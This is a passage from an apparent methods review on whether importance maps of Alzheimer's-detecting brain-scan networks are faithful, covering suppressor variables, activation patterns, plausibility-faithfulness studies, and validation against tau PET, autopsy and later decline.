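Even without circularity, a match between an importance map and a reference map is strong evidence of faithfulness only if unfaithful maps rarely match. A mismatch can also mislead, because a faithful map can differ from the reference for good reasons.

### The odds before and after a match

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a match on the odds that a map is faithful:

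odds after = odds before × P(match if faithful) / P(match if unfaithful).

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, using made-up rates, that faithful maps match the reference 80% of the time and unfaithful maps 50% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1.6, so a match moves even odds that a map is faithful to 1.6 to 1, a probability of about 62%. If unfaithful maps matched only 10% of the time, the ratio would be 8 and the probability about 89%.

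When faithful importance maps match known disease biology equally often in two cases, a match is stronger evidence of faithfulness in the case where unfaithful maps match less often. Researchers therefore can't judge how strongly a match supports a map without knowing how often unfaithful maps match.

Repeating the check with the same explanation method helps less than it seems to, because the matches aren't independent. Three independent matches, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.6, would raise even odds to about 80%, but when all three come from the same method, the second and third may add almost nothing.

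The philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test leads to a similar conclusion. A test of a claim is severe if the claim would probably have failed it had the claim been false. Rubinov points out that circular analyses violate even Mayo's minimum requirement, which she sums up as "bad evidence, no test". A comparison that half of all unfaithful maps would pass is a weak test of faithfulness, while one that only a tenth would pass is fairly severe. Judging severity doesn't require a starting probability, which helps because nobody knows what share of published maps are faithful.

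How severe a test is also depends on the claim being tested. Finding high scores in the hippocampus is a severe test of the claim that the software aligned the map with the atlas correctly, because a badly misaligned map would show them elsewhere. It is a much weaker test of the claim that the network relies on the hippocampus.

### Why unfaithful maps often match

Brain anatomy and image contrast shape every importance map, which is how an untrained network's map could correlate at 0.40 with a dementia meta-analysis. A null comparison for faithfulness can even use a picture made without any network.

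Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, included such pictures when they tested 16 explanation methods. They trained networks to recognise small block shapes that they had placed on noisy backgrounds, so they knew which pixels mattered. One of their null pictures came from a Laplace filter, which marks edges. When the shapes could appear anywhere on a smoothly varying background, the filter located them better than nearly all of the explanation methods did. The researchers caution that the shapes in this task stood out unusually clearly.

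Edge filters do worse when the signal has no sharp border. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) shows examples of brain slices with soft-edged artificial lesions where the filters failed. But the hippocampus lies next to dark fluid, so an edge filter might well match an Alzheimer's reference. Running one on the same scans would take minutes and would show how much of the match could come from edges alone.

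Another reason is that broad references are easier to match by chance. Suppose a reference covers a third of the brain's regions, and researchers count a match if it includes at least two of a map's top five regions. Five regions drawn at random would match about 54% of the time. If the reference covered only a tenth of the regions, they would match about 8% of the time. These figures are close to the 50% and 10% in the first example, but here they differ only because of the size of the reference.

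Disease effects are correlated across regions. A patient with a badly shrunken hippocampus usually has a shrunken amygdala and enlarged ventricles, and an Alzheimer's reference includes all three. If a network relies on the amygdala and the explanation method wrongly credits the hippocampus, the importance map still matches the reference, because the comparison can only detect errors that assign importance to regions outside it.

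### Conflicting results for relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation produced maps that agreed fairly well with meta-analyses in the studies by Leonardsen and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. In Siegel and colleagues' tasks with known signals, the method often put high scores far from the target. The studies differ in several ways, so the conflicting results do not by themselves show that the method is unfaithful or that its agreement with the literature was spurious.

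Different propagation rules or network designs might explain some of the gap, and some of the distant scores may have marked suppressor variables that the networks used.

The difference between the tasks probably matters most. In most of Siegel and colleagues' tasks, only one small region was supposed to matter, whereas dementia affects many regions at once. If a method misplaces relevance from the hippocampus onto the wall of a nearby ventricle, that is an error in a single-region task but can count as a match with a dementia reference. The same flaw could therefore produce both sets of results.

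Leonardsen and colleagues' masking test is evidence that their maps found tissue their network depended on, at the scale of cubes 15 voxels wide. On balance, relevance propagation seems able to find the general area that a dementia network uses, but relying on it to tell neighbouring structures apart is risky. A direct test would be to run Siegel and colleagues' tasks on networks with the same designs as the dementia networks, using the same propagation rules.

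### Head size as a suppressor

A faithful map of an excellent model can also fail to match the reference. Suppose that hippocampal volume is x₁ = s + d and head size is x₂ = d. The disease signal s and the head-size variation d are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The best linear model subtracts head size from hippocampal volume:

x₁ − x₂ = (s + d) − d = s.

The model's weights are (1, −1), and it recovers the disease signal perfectly. Head size is a suppressor variable because it would explain none of the variation in s on its own.

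The model corrects hippocampal volume for head size, which is sensible. If a person's hippocampal volume is 1.5 units below average and their head size is average, the model gives −1.5, a sign of disease. If their head size is also 1.5 units below average, the model gives 0. Researchers make the same correction when they divide regional volumes by head size.

A faithful explanation has to give head size a large share of the importance. But Alzheimer's disease doesn't change head size, so that importance would look like an error when compared with a reference map.

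Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) introduced this example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, with a brain signal in place of the disease and a disturbance such as the heartbeat in place of head size. In another of their examples, an input with no information about the class gets twice the weight of the informative one. The informative input correlates with the class at 0.83 and the other at 0.04, but the best combination of the two correlates at 0.92. Looking only at the highest-ranking inputs therefore doesn't solve the problem.

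*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows that in a similar two-input problem, gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and the usual form of Shapley values (which average an input's contribution over all combinations of the other inputs) all give importance to a suppressor. Tests that remove an input and measure the loss of accuracy do too. In the head-size example, setting the weight of head size to zero raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1, while removing hippocampal volume raises it to 2.

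Counterfactual explanations do the same. If the model's cut-off is 0, the smallest change that moves the first person to the cut-off raises hippocampal volume by 0.75 and lowers head size by 0.75. This describes the model accurately, but reducing head size would not treat Alzheimer's disease.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming et al., 2021) treats importance assigned to a suppressor as a mistake, because its definition requires an important input to be statistically associated with the target. The paper uses this definition because people often assume such an association when they see a high score. The definition suits a search for biomarkers, but an auditor needs to know that the model's output will change if a scanner distorts a suppressor such as head size.

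Suppressors also complicate the search for shortcuts. Clark and colleagues mention that a network can use the background of a photograph to judge the lighting and correct the brightness of the object. A neuroimaging network might similarly use an unaffected brain region to correct for the scanner's effects on the image. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes more generally that high importance on a sensitive attribute may only mean that the model is removing that attribute's influence from other inputs.

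One way to tell a suppressor from a shortcut is to train a new model on the suspicious region alone. The new model can do better than chance if the region carries a shortcut that works by itself, but not if the region is a pure suppressor.

### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues proposed the transformation that Tian and Zalesky used to get more reliable edge scores. It converts weights, which describe how to combine the inputs to extract a signal, into an activation pattern, which describes how strongly that signal is present in each input.

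Let ŝ be the model's output and x the list of inputs. The aim is to write the inputs as

x = aŝ + ε,

where a is the activation pattern and ε is whatever the output doesn't explain, so it is uncorrelated with ŝ. Multiplying both sides by ŝ and averaging (with all variables centred on zero) removes ε and leaves

a = Cov(x, ŝ) / Var(ŝ).

In the head-size example, ŝ = s. Hippocampal volume has covariance 1 with s, head size has covariance 0 with s, and s has variance 1. The weights (1, −1) therefore become the activation pattern (1, 0), which agrees with the reference.

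Haufe and colleagues compared the weights and activation patterns of three linear classifiers on simulated 64-channel recordings in which a disturbance partly overlapped with the signal. The weights correlated with the true location of the signal at 0.44 to 0.76, and the activation patterns at 0.96 to 0.99.

The transformation has also worked on real scans. *Correlation Constraints for Regression Models* applies it to a linear model that estimates age from grey matter. In the resulting map, values fell with age in deep cortical areas and rose at the borders of grey matter, probably because older people have more fluid there.

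The transformation assumes a linear model, and the pattern is only as good as the signal the model extracts. Suppose the model subtracts only half of head size, so its weights are (1, −0.5). Its output still varies partly with head size, and the activation pattern becomes (1.2, 0.4), which again includes head size.

A more serious drawback for validation is that agreement can become almost automatic. Haufe and colleagues point out that for a model fitted by ordinary least squares, the activation pattern is proportional to the covariance between each input and the target. Researchers can calculate this covariance without a model, and when they compare patients with controls, it is just the group difference in each region. If an activation pattern from such a model matches a morphometry study, the match shows that two groups of patients have similar atrophy, but it reveals very little about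 which regions the model uses.

### When one region is enough

Redundancy causes the opposite mismatch, in which the map leaves out regions that the disease affects. Suppose Alzheimer's disease shrinks the left and right hippocampus equally, and a model uses only the left because the right would add almost no information. A faithful map marks only the left hippocampus, although the reference marks both.

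The table compares the weights with the activation patterns in these examples. In the last row, the two volumes have equal variance and correlate at 0.9.

| Inputs | Weights | Activation pattern | What the disease affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus, head size | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | The hippocampus only |
| Hippocampus, head size (half corrected) | (1, −0.5) | (1.2, 0.4) | The hippocampus only |
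| Left hippocampus, right hippocampus | (1, 0) | (1, 0.9) | Both sides equally |

In the first row, the transformation removes from the map an input that the model uses. In the last row, it adds an input that the model ignores, so erasing the right hippocampus from a scan would not change the prediction. Both changes make the map describe the disease better and the model worse, so activation patterns are useful for studying the disease but unsuitable as evidence of faithfulness.

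Researchers who expect redundancy can choose a statistic that doesn't penalize omissions. Clark and colleagues used the share of total importance that falls inside the correct area, because a network that needs only part of that area is equally correct. If the correct area consists of the left and right hippocampus, both the same size, and a map marks all of one and nothing else, this share is 100%, while the Dice overlap is 0.67. The share still counts importance assigned to suppressors as an error.

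Suppressors and redundancy both make faithful maps match known biology less often, so a match or mismatch is weaker evidence of whether a map is faithful. Suppose they reduce the match rate for faithful maps from 80% to 60%, and unfaithful maps still match 50% of the time. If a map initially has a 50% chance of being faithful, a match raises that chance to only 55%, and a mismatch lowers it to only 44%.

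### Nonlinear networks

Wilming and colleagues' proofs cover only a linear problem, but the XAI-TRIS benchmark extends the question to nonlinear ones. In one of its tasks, each image contains two shapes. In one class, both shapes are brighter or both are darker than the background, and in the other, one is brighter and one is darker, so neither shape reveals the class by itself.

Clark and colleagues created suppressors by smoothing the background noise. Pixels next to a shape then resemble the noise underneath it, so a network can use them to remove noise from the signal. The explanation methods usually located the shapes less well on smoothed noise than on ordinary noise. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two methods that extend activation patterns to deep networks, did well on the linear task but generalised poorly to most of the nonlinear ones.

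The same explanation method could also produce maps of very different quality for a convolutional network and a simpler fully connected one, even when both classified the images well. A network's good accuracy therefore does not guarantee that an explanation method will work on it.

Gjølbye and colleagues' method, PatternLocal, makes the transformation local. It first fits a linear model to the network's behaviour around one image, as LIME does. It then calculates an activation pattern for that linear model, giving more weight to training images similar to that image.

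In one toy example, the inputs are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the class depends on the sign of s₁s₂. The ideal network calculates (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), using x₃ to cancel d. Its gradient for this suppressor is s₁ − s₂, which is rarely zero, so gradients give x₃ importance in nearly every sample. PatternLocal's scores for x₃ were close to zero.

PatternLocal also outperformed existing methods on most of the XAI-TRIS tasks, and in the published examples from the artificial-lesion slices it located the lesions better than LIME. But the researchers tuned the settings of every method against the known answer, which doesn't exist for a clinical scan. PatternLocal needs enough similar training images, too. Brain scans suit it better than photographs in one respect, because software can align them so that the same position shows the same anatomy in every scan.

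### Do plausible maps tend to be faithful?

The likelihood ratio would be large if plausible maps were usually faithful. A few studies have measured both properties on the same models.

*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) tested 16 explanation methods on a network that graded brain tumours from four types of MRI scan with about 88% accuracy. It scored the plausibility of each importance map by the share of importance inside the tumour, giving more weight to the scan types that mattered most to the network.

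They first asked whether plausibility could warn a doctor of a wrong prediction. For 12 of the 16 methods, plausibility differed significantly between right and wrong predictions, but the two groups of scores overlapped too much for a doctor to rely on an individual map as a warning.

To measure faithfulness, Jin and colleagues trained another network on artificial tumours. They arranged the data so that one scan type always showed the correct tumour shape, and confirmed that the network relied on it. A perfect map would score 1. The best method, guided backpropagation, averaged 0.49, and 14 of the 16 methods averaged less than 0.25. SmoothGrad, the most accurate method in Siegel and colleagues' tests, averaged only 0.03. The tumour types differed in outline, which may have favoured guided backpropagation because it tends to highlight edges.

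Across the 16 methods, the published averages for plausibility on real tumours and faithfulness on artificial ones correlate at about 0.73. This is the best evidence here that plausibility is informative. However, the same formula produced both scores, so a method that concentrates its importance scores on tumours will do well on both. Jin and colleagues also removed the highest-scoring parts of the scans and measured how much faster accuracy fell than with random removal. Plausibility correlates with this measure at only about 0.14. LIME did best on the removal test, although its maps were among the less plausible.

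Experts also find plausibility hard to judge. Six neurosurgeons rated how well the maps fitted their clinical judgement, and their agreement was close to chance by one measure (a kappa of −0.02) and low by another. Jin and colleagues observed that doctors tended to assume the maps were completely faithful, and accepted or rejected the network's suggestion according to how plausible its map looked.

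More recent evidence comes from language models. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested three models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, using examples in which people had marked the words that justify the answer. It measured plausibility as the overlap between those words and the 20% of words with the highest importance scores. To measure faithfulness, it kept only the high-scoring words and checked how often they preserved the model's answer better than random sets of the same size. The correlation between plausibility and faithfulness was below 0.04 in absolute value for all three models.

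With about 400 examples per model, Basu and Chakraborty had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, so they can't exclude a weaker one. Their faithfulness measure also varied with how they removed the words not marked as important, and this instability makes any real correlation look smaller. For one model on this task, the important words beat random ones 86% of the time when they deleted the rest, but only 43% of the time when they replaced the rest with words from other texts.

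Jin and colleagues' averages also compare methods, showing whether those that produce plausible maps tend to be faithful, which helps a researcher choose a method. Basu and Chakraborty's correlations compare explanations from one method, showing whether the more plausible ones are also more faithful. A doctor looking at a single patient's map needs the second kind of evidence. Basu and Chakraborty's result is discouraging, but it comes from language models and may not apply to brain scans. An equivalent study of scans would have to measure plausibility and faithfulness for each patient.

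### The case for plausibility checks

The strongest argument for checking plausibility is that it catches gross errors with little effort. If software flips a map from left to right, aligns it with the wrong atlas or computes scores for the wrong output, the result will often look absurd. A check can be useful for catching these errors even if passing it is only weak evidence that a map is faithful. For example, suppose half of all maps are faithful, and 95% of faithful maps and 70% of unfaithful ones pass. A map that passes then has a 58% chance of being faithful, while one that fails has a 14% chance.

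In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration propose checking first whether a method gives consistent maps, then whether the maps are plausible, and then whether they are faithful. Only methods that pass all three would go on to studies with doctors, which are expensive.

The researchers tried the first three checks on artificial mammograms, using a network that detects breast lesions. Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the network to see which ones matter, was both more plausible and more faithful than Eigen CAM, which summarises the network's main activity patterns. Plausibility was a good guide to faithfulness in this case, but the network's task was to find lesions whose exact locations the researchers knew. Plausibility may be a less reliable guide for a dementia network, which has no single lesion to find.

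The proposed order could also lead researchers to discard a faithful explanation method, as Lago and colleagues' own example shows. They describe a flawed network that recognises sick patients from information printed in the background of the image. A faithful map would mark the background and score low on plausibility, which could lead to rejecting the method that had exposed the problem. Researchers should treat an implausible map as a reason to investigate the network, the software and the method, without assuming which is at fault.

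Plausible maps might also help doctors directly. A map that marks a small tumour can draw a doctor's attention to it, and the doctor can then check the scan. This makes the map useful even if the network relied on something else. The benefit is probably smaller in Alzheimer's disease, where doctors already know to look at the hippocampus.

Lago and colleagues say that only a study with medical professionals can establish such a benefit, for example by comparing their accuracy or speed with and without the maps. They didn't run one, but they cite research in which readers performed worse after seeing deliberately incorrect computer marks. Wilming and colleagues describe a less obvious risk, in which a pathologist recognises the familiar parts of a map and ignores the rest. The map then strengthens the pathologist's existing beliefs, whether or not the network used those parts.

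## Tests against individual patients, independent biomarkers and other diseases

Unfaithful maps often match known biology because one typical pattern of Alzheimer's damage fits nearly every patient. A map that always shows this pattern should fail tests in which the expected pattern varies, either between patients, whose tissue loss and tau differ in location and amount, or between diseases that damage different regions. Researchers can also compare a map with evidence from outside the MRI scan, or test whether it helps forecast decline. Published studies have done all of these tests, but usually in a form that an unfaithful map could still pass.

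### Relevance and volume in the same person

In an early patient-level test, Dyrba and colleagues (2021) reported a correlation of −0.87 between hippocampal relevance and hippocampal volume across all 474 people in the German cohort, from healthy controls to patients with dementia. According to the published averages, differences between the three diagnostic groups account for about 45% of the variation in hippocampal volume in this cohort. A score based only on diagnosis could therefore have a correlation with volume as strong as −0.67 (the square root of 0.45 is about 0.67). The correlation for whole-brain relevance, −0.62, is close to that limit. Calculating the correlation within each diagnostic group would remove the effect of differences between groups.

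The volumes also came from the network's own input, which was each voxel's deviation from the expected amount of grey matter. The researchers corrected hippocampal volume in the same way and used the same mask to measure volume and relevance, so the corrected volume is essentially the sum of the input values inside the mask. Relevance propagation gives no relevance to zero values, so a hippocampus with exactly the expected grey matter gets none, while a shrunken one can get a lot. An untrained network might show some of the same relationship between volume and relevance.

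But training does affect the correlation. The researchers also trained ten networks in cross-validation, on largely the same people, and these networks' correlations ranged from −0.88 to −0.44, with a median of −0.84. If the input alone produced the relationship, it should have been about equally strong in all ten. Networks with a stronger correlation also tended to separate mild cognitive impairment from normal ageing better (r = 0.61, p = 0.059), but ten networks are too few to be sure.

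### Region size and brightness

Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues (2025), in *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*, extended this kind of test to the whole brain. Their networks estimated age from the scans of adults aged 18 to 82 and were wrong by about four years on average. For 1,855 people, the researchers added up the relevance in each region and correlated it with the region's volume or thickness. The strongest correlation was 0.69, for the right lateral ventricle. In the left cerebellum, relevance was higher in people with less grey matter (−0.52). In 42 of 68 cortical regions, relevance was higher in people with a thinner cortex, but the correlations were weak, averaging −0.20.

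Hofmann and colleagues write that using the sum keeps region size from influencing the scores. That is true if the network treats a region as a unit. But if the relevance of each voxel is unrelated to the region's size, a region with more voxels has a larger sum.

How strong this effect is depends on how much the region's volume varies between people. Suppose the standard deviation of ventricular volume is 60% of its mean, and that of relevance per voxel is 50% of its mean and unrelated to volume. Summed relevance then correlates with volume at 0.72, slightly more than the published figure. For a grey-matter region whose volume varies by only 12%, the correlation is 0.23. Size alone therefore can't explain the grey-matter results, which mostly went in the opposite direction. It may not fully explain the ventricular result either, because relevance in this study could be negative (evidence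 for a younger age). If positive and negative values nearly cancelled across people, size would have little effect.

Age is a second possible explanation. Older people have larger ventricles, and their scans have more total relevance because their predicted age is higher. If ventricular volume correlated with age at 0.6 and ventricular relevance with age at 0.8, volume and relevance would correlate at 0.48 even without any other connection. The published correlations don't control for age. Comparing people of the same age, and using relevance per voxel as well as summed relevance, would show how much of the 0.69 correlation remains.

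The researchers expected high relevance in perivascular spaces, the small fluid-filled gaps around blood vessels, whose volume rose with age in these participants (r = 0.40). In networks trained on T1-weighted scans, however, the spaces had no more relevance than the rest of the brain. In networks trained on FLAIR scans, they had more than the brain's average, but not more than the average of the voxels that counted towards an older age. Around the basal ganglia, where the spaces are larger and easier to detect, there was no difference in either type of scan.

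The networks may have ignored the perivascular spaces, or the method may have been unable to show their use, since dark fluid gets little or no relevance in T1-weighted scans. Hofmann and colleagues therefore widened the masks by one and two voxels to include the borders of the spaces, which didn't change the result. The ventricles contain the same dark fluid, so much of their relevance probably comes from their walls. A direct test of the networks would be to fill the perivascular spaces with the brightness of the surrounding tissue and check whether the predicted age falls.

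### AdaptAD

*AdaptAD*, published in November 2026, is a good example of current practice. The network assigns people to one of three stages (healthy, mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's dementia). It is a vision transformer pretrained on photographs and then adapted with scans from 597 ADNI participants. Its input is 16 slices of each scan, eight coronal (parallel to the face) and eight axial (horizontal), positioned to pass through the medial temporal lobe. The researchers fixed the design in advance and tested the finished network once on an outside cohort.

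The researchers computed SmoothGrad maps for 76 patients whom the network had classified correctly, using only scans held out from training. For each of 14 regions, they calculated an enrichment ratio, which is the region's share of the importance divided by its share of the volume that the slices cover. The ratio was 2.82 for the lateral ventricles, 2.06 for the parahippocampal gyrus and 1.74 for the hippocampus. It was 0.32 for the frontal pole and 0.28 for the lateral occipital cortex. They regard these last two as control regions because early Alzheimer's disease largely spares them.

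Including control regions is better than listing only the highest-scoring regions, but these two were unlikely to score highly. The coronal slices don't reach either of them, so they appear only in the axial slices, which the network barely uses. Hiding all eight axial slices lowered the area under the curve (averaged over the three stages) only from 0.751 to 0.745, while hiding the coronal slices lowered it to 0.704. A fairer control would be a region that the coronal slices cross but the disease spares.

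The high ratio for the ventricles may partly come from brightness. *AdaptAD* multiplies the gradient by the input, and the preprocessing sets the average brightness of the brain to zero. If the maps use these standardised values, fluid 2.5 standard deviations below the average would get five times the score of grey matter 0.5 below it, for the same gradient. A black baseline has the opposite bias and hides dark voxels. The multiplication also means that these are not the plain SmoothGrad maps that did well in the tests by Siegel and colleagues.

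The researchers applied the same method to six other networks, and all six concentrated on the ventricles, at 2.2 to 4.0 times the expected share. One was a three-dimensional network that performed poorly on ADNI (0.616, where 0.5 is chance), so a focus on the ventricles is weak evidence that a network has learned to stage the disease. The network with the strongest focus on the medial temporal lobe was less accurate than *AdaptAD*, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers conclude that the location of the evidence did not determine accuracy.

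The researchers ran the weight-randomisation check on 30 people and report only the correlation between the maps before and after randomisation. Enrichment ratios for the randomised network would be more informative, because two maps can correlate weakly and still both have higher scores in the ventricles.

The best evidence of what the network uses comes from hiding single slices. Hiding a coronal slice through the front of the hippocampus changed a person's disease score, which runs from 0 to 2, by about 0.05 to 0.06 on average, compared with 0.01 or less for an upper axial slice. This supports the maps at the scale of a slice, but those coronal slices also contain part of the ventricles, so the test can't separate the effects of the two structures.

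*AdaptAD* also reports that, among patients with dementia, each patient's disease score correlated at 0.59 with a clinical rating of severity, which diagnosis alone can't explain. This correlation validates the network's output, but the researchers didn't compare each patient's map with the same patient's atrophy, tau or later decline. They caution that the maps do not show where pathology is.

### Evidence from outside the scan

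Atrophy measurements and importance maps from the same MRI scan share its errors, such as those from head movement. Evidence from another source avoids these shared errors, but only some of the available kinds can show where the disease is.

| Evidence | Location | What it can test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau PET | Whole brain | Whether a map follows the patient's own pattern | Tau and tissue loss only partly coincide |
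| Autopsy | A few sampled regions | The same, with direct evidence of pathology | Few people, and time passes between scan and death |
| Plasma p-tau217, a form of tau in the blood | None | The diagnosis and the network's output | It can't tell a right region from a wrong one |
| Later decline | None | Whether a map adds information to a forecast | The network's output already predicts decline |

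A few studies have used autopsies. *Multimodal deep learning for Alzheimer’s disease dementia assessment* reports that the patterns its models detected correspond closely with lesions found at autopsy. *Disease‐driven domain generalization for neuroimaging‐based assessment of Alzheimer's disease* used data from 23 people who had died within a year of their last MRI scan. Pathologists had rated amyloid deposits, tau tangles and neuritic plaques from 0 to 3 in six regions, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the attention their network gave each region.

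The short interval before death makes this a strong design, but the sample of 23 people is small. Within a single region, a correlation has to exceed about 0.41 to be significant at the 5% level. Pooling the six regions gives 138 pairs of values but brings back the problem of the fixed picture. If nearly everyone has more tangles in the hippocampus than in the occipital cortex, one map used for all 23 people would produce a positive correlation. Subtracting each region's average across people first would prevent that.

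Autopsy can also supply the diagnoses used to train a network. Chattopadhyay, Kush and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies*, trained models to recognise six pathologies confirmed by pathologists. They note that Lewy bodies (clumps of the protein alpha-synuclein), TDP-43 and amyloid in the blood vessels are each present in 30% to 80% of people with Alzheimer's disease. Confirmed diagnoses make it less likely that a network learned a doctor's impression of the scan. But the researchers compared their importance maps with voxel-based morphometry, so they were again checking the maps against atrophy. A bright hippocampus on the tau map could still reflect TDP-43, which is also associated with a small hippocampus.

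Tau PET offers larger samples, but even a perfect importance map of an MRI network wouldn't match it closely. In the models of Pulze and colleagues, brain structure explained a share of the variation in tau that corresponds to correlations of about 0.69 to 0.75. If a map correlates at 0.8 with a patient's tissue loss, and tissue loss correlates at 0.73 with tau, the expected correlation between the map and tau is 0.8 × 0.73 = 0.58, assuming the two have no other connection. Researchers should calculate such a limit before deciding what counts as a poor match.

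### A validated output is not a validated explanation

Some networks output a brain map, and readers can easily mistake a test of that map for a test of an explanation. In *Neuropathologically validated MRI to tau PET synthesis via Covariate-modulated attention networks*, Borhi, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 1,250 pairs of MRI and tau PET scans. The network generates an artificial tau PET scan from a new person's MRI scan and facts such as age, genetic risk and, if available, p-tau217.

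They checked the network on 99 ADNI participants who were later autopsied. People in Braak stages III and IV had more artificial tau in the temporal lobe and posterior cingulate than people in stages I and II, and in stages V and VI it extended further into the cortex. Individuals with more artificial tau in the temporal regions also tended to be at a later stage. This is good evidence that the output is informative about real tau.

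It doesn't show how the network arrived at the output. A bright temporal lobe on the artificial scan means that the network predicts tau there, and the reason could be a thin temporal cortex on the MRI scan or a high p-tau217 value in the blood. The network can easily use the blood value, because separate models first estimate the tau in each region from the blood markers, other personal data and regional MRI measurements, and the network then inserts these estimates into the matching regions of the image. A p-tau217 value was available for 99% of the 99 people.

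The other inputs evidently matter a great deal. Standard image networks without them typically reached an average regional correlation with real tau below 0.15, compared with 0.52 for the full system. In a second autopsy group of 475 people without p-tau217 blood results, the artificial scans still followed the Braak stages, so the blood test isn't the only source of the pattern.

The artificial scans also separated patients with dementia from healthy people better than the real scans did, with an area under the curve of 0.99 compared with 0.82. The full group of 63 also included people with mild cognitive impairment. An exact copy of a real tau scan couldn't do better than the original. The artificial scans may have done better because the system also estimates each person's score on a cognitive test and uses it to generate the image.

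To explain the output, researchers would have to change the inputs, for example by combining one person's MRI scan with another person's blood values and checking whether the artificial tau changes with the scan or the blood values. More accurate systems still need this test. *Generating synthetic tau-PET scans in Alzheimer’s disease* used data from 5,191 people and reached correlations of 0.77 to 0.86 with real tau in the main regions, but its inputs also include blood markers when available.

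### Predicting decline

Later decline is a demanding test of an importance map because nobody knows the outcome when the scan is made. However, a network that recognises dementia usually predicts it too. In *AdaptAD*, 17 of the 21 people with mild cognitive impairment who were later diagnosed with dementia had disease scores in the top third. Many importance maps contain the network's output in some form, so they will also predict decline. A map therefore has to improve a forecast that already includes the network's output, age and total brain volume.

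Martin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis*, applied eleven explanation methods to two kinds of network. They then trained a separate model to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop dementia. The prediction improved when this model used the mean importance across a person's map as well as the network's probability of Alzheimer's disease.

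This shows that the mean contains useful information, but it can't support a claim about regions, because shuffling a map's scores among its voxels would leave the mean unchanged. Leonardsen and colleagues came closer by deriving 64 variables from their maps, which added slightly to a forecast that already included the network's output. Researchers could test the regions by comparing a forecast based on the regional scores with one based on the same scores shuffled among the regions, differently for each person.

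### Telling diseases apart

An importance map that marks the hippocampus is expected when the network separates healthy people from patients whose disease shrinks it. The same map is not clearly correct if the network has to separate two diseases that both shrink the hippocampus, because shrinkage there may not distinguish them.

Iizuka, Fukasawa and Kameyama (2019), in *Deep-learning-based imaging-classification identified cingulate island sign in dementia with Lewy bodies*, trained a network to distinguish this disease from Alzheimer's disease on images of blood flow. In dementia with Lewy bodies, blood flow is relatively normal in the posterior cingulate but reduced in the neighbouring cortex, so the region looks like an island on the scan. They examined whether the network emphasised this island, a specific test that a map showing only general features of dementia would be unlikely to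 pass.

Wang (2025), in *Detecting Pathology‐Confirmed Neurodegenerative Patterns in Mixed‐Dementia*, trained a network on MRI scans from 423 people with dementia and 361 controls, with diagnoses confirmed at autopsy. Wang made separate maps for Alzheimer's, vascular and Lewy body dementia. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list the network's balanced accuracy as about 84% for the first two but only 62% for Lewy body dementia. Guessing would give 50%, so even a faithful map of the Lewy body output would mostly explain a weak classifier.

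*Deep learning‐based MRI analysis reveals Lewy body co‐pathology accelerates brain aging* compared average importance maps from a brain-age network between groups with different pathologies. Importance in the amygdala, hippocampus and entorhinal cortex was higher in people with Alzheimer's pathology, and most widespread in those who also had Lewy bodies. The paper treats the maps as a source of hypotheses, which is sensible because people whose brains look older may simply have higher importance everywhere.

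Separate maps become much more useful if researchers compare each one with both the right and the wrong reference. Suppose one network separates Alzheimer's patients from controls, and another separates patients with frontotemporal dementia from controls. The researchers run both on the same set of scans and get these made-up correlations:

| Network | Alzheimer's reference | Frontotemporal reference |
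|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Frontotemporal | 0.45 | 0.62 |

The correct pairs add up to 1.22 and the swapped pairs to 0.95, a difference of 0.27. An edge filter would produce the same map in both rows, so its difference would be zero however well it matched the two references. This comparison therefore removes the agreement that comes only from anatomy. It doesn't remove confounds, since the scans for the two diseases may come from different hospitals.

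### A protocol for one study

In this example, a team has trained a convolutional network on T1-weighted scans of 500 patients with dementia and abnormal amyloid, and 500 healthy people with normal amyloid. Another 150 patients, who were not in the training data, have had a tau PET scan within six months of their MRI. The team wants to claim that the network detects Alzheimer's disease from the tissue loss the disease causes, and that a patient's map shows where the network detected that loss. The thresholds below are examples, and the team should set its own before it starts.

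1. The team chooses the explanation method on tasks with a known answer. It trains networks of the same design to estimate corrected measurements of single regions, as Siegel and colleagues did, and adds one task that requires two regions. A method passes if the target is among the top three regions in at least 90% of people and fewer than 10% of maps have very high scores far away. If no method passes, the team can't base a claim about regions on a map, however convincing the dementia maps look. If a method finds the right lobe but confuses the hippocampus with the ventricle beside it, the claim has to be about lobes.

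2. Before anyone computes a dementia map, the team registers its predictions in a dated public document. It lists regions that should score highly, such as the hippocampus, entorhinal cortex, amygdala and inferior temporal cortex, and regions that should score low, such as the primary visual cortex. The low list leaves out the precentral gyrus, where preserved cortex can help a model. The document also fixes the smoothing, the summary for each region and the reference map, which must come from other cohorts. If regions from the low list outrank those from the high list, that counts against the claim, and the team can't rescue it by finding a paper on the visual cortex in Alzheimer's disease.

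3. The team trains 19 networks of the same design to estimate age and maps the same patients with them. Suppose the dementia map correlates with the reference at 0.60. If even one age network reaches 0.60, the team can't cite the match as evidence that the network learned anything specific to dementia. The team also pastes healthy tissue into the top five regions of each patient's map and, for comparison, into the top five from an age network. If the predicted probability of dementia falls no further with the dementia network's own regions, the map has failed as an explanation, and good agreement with the literature can't make up for that.

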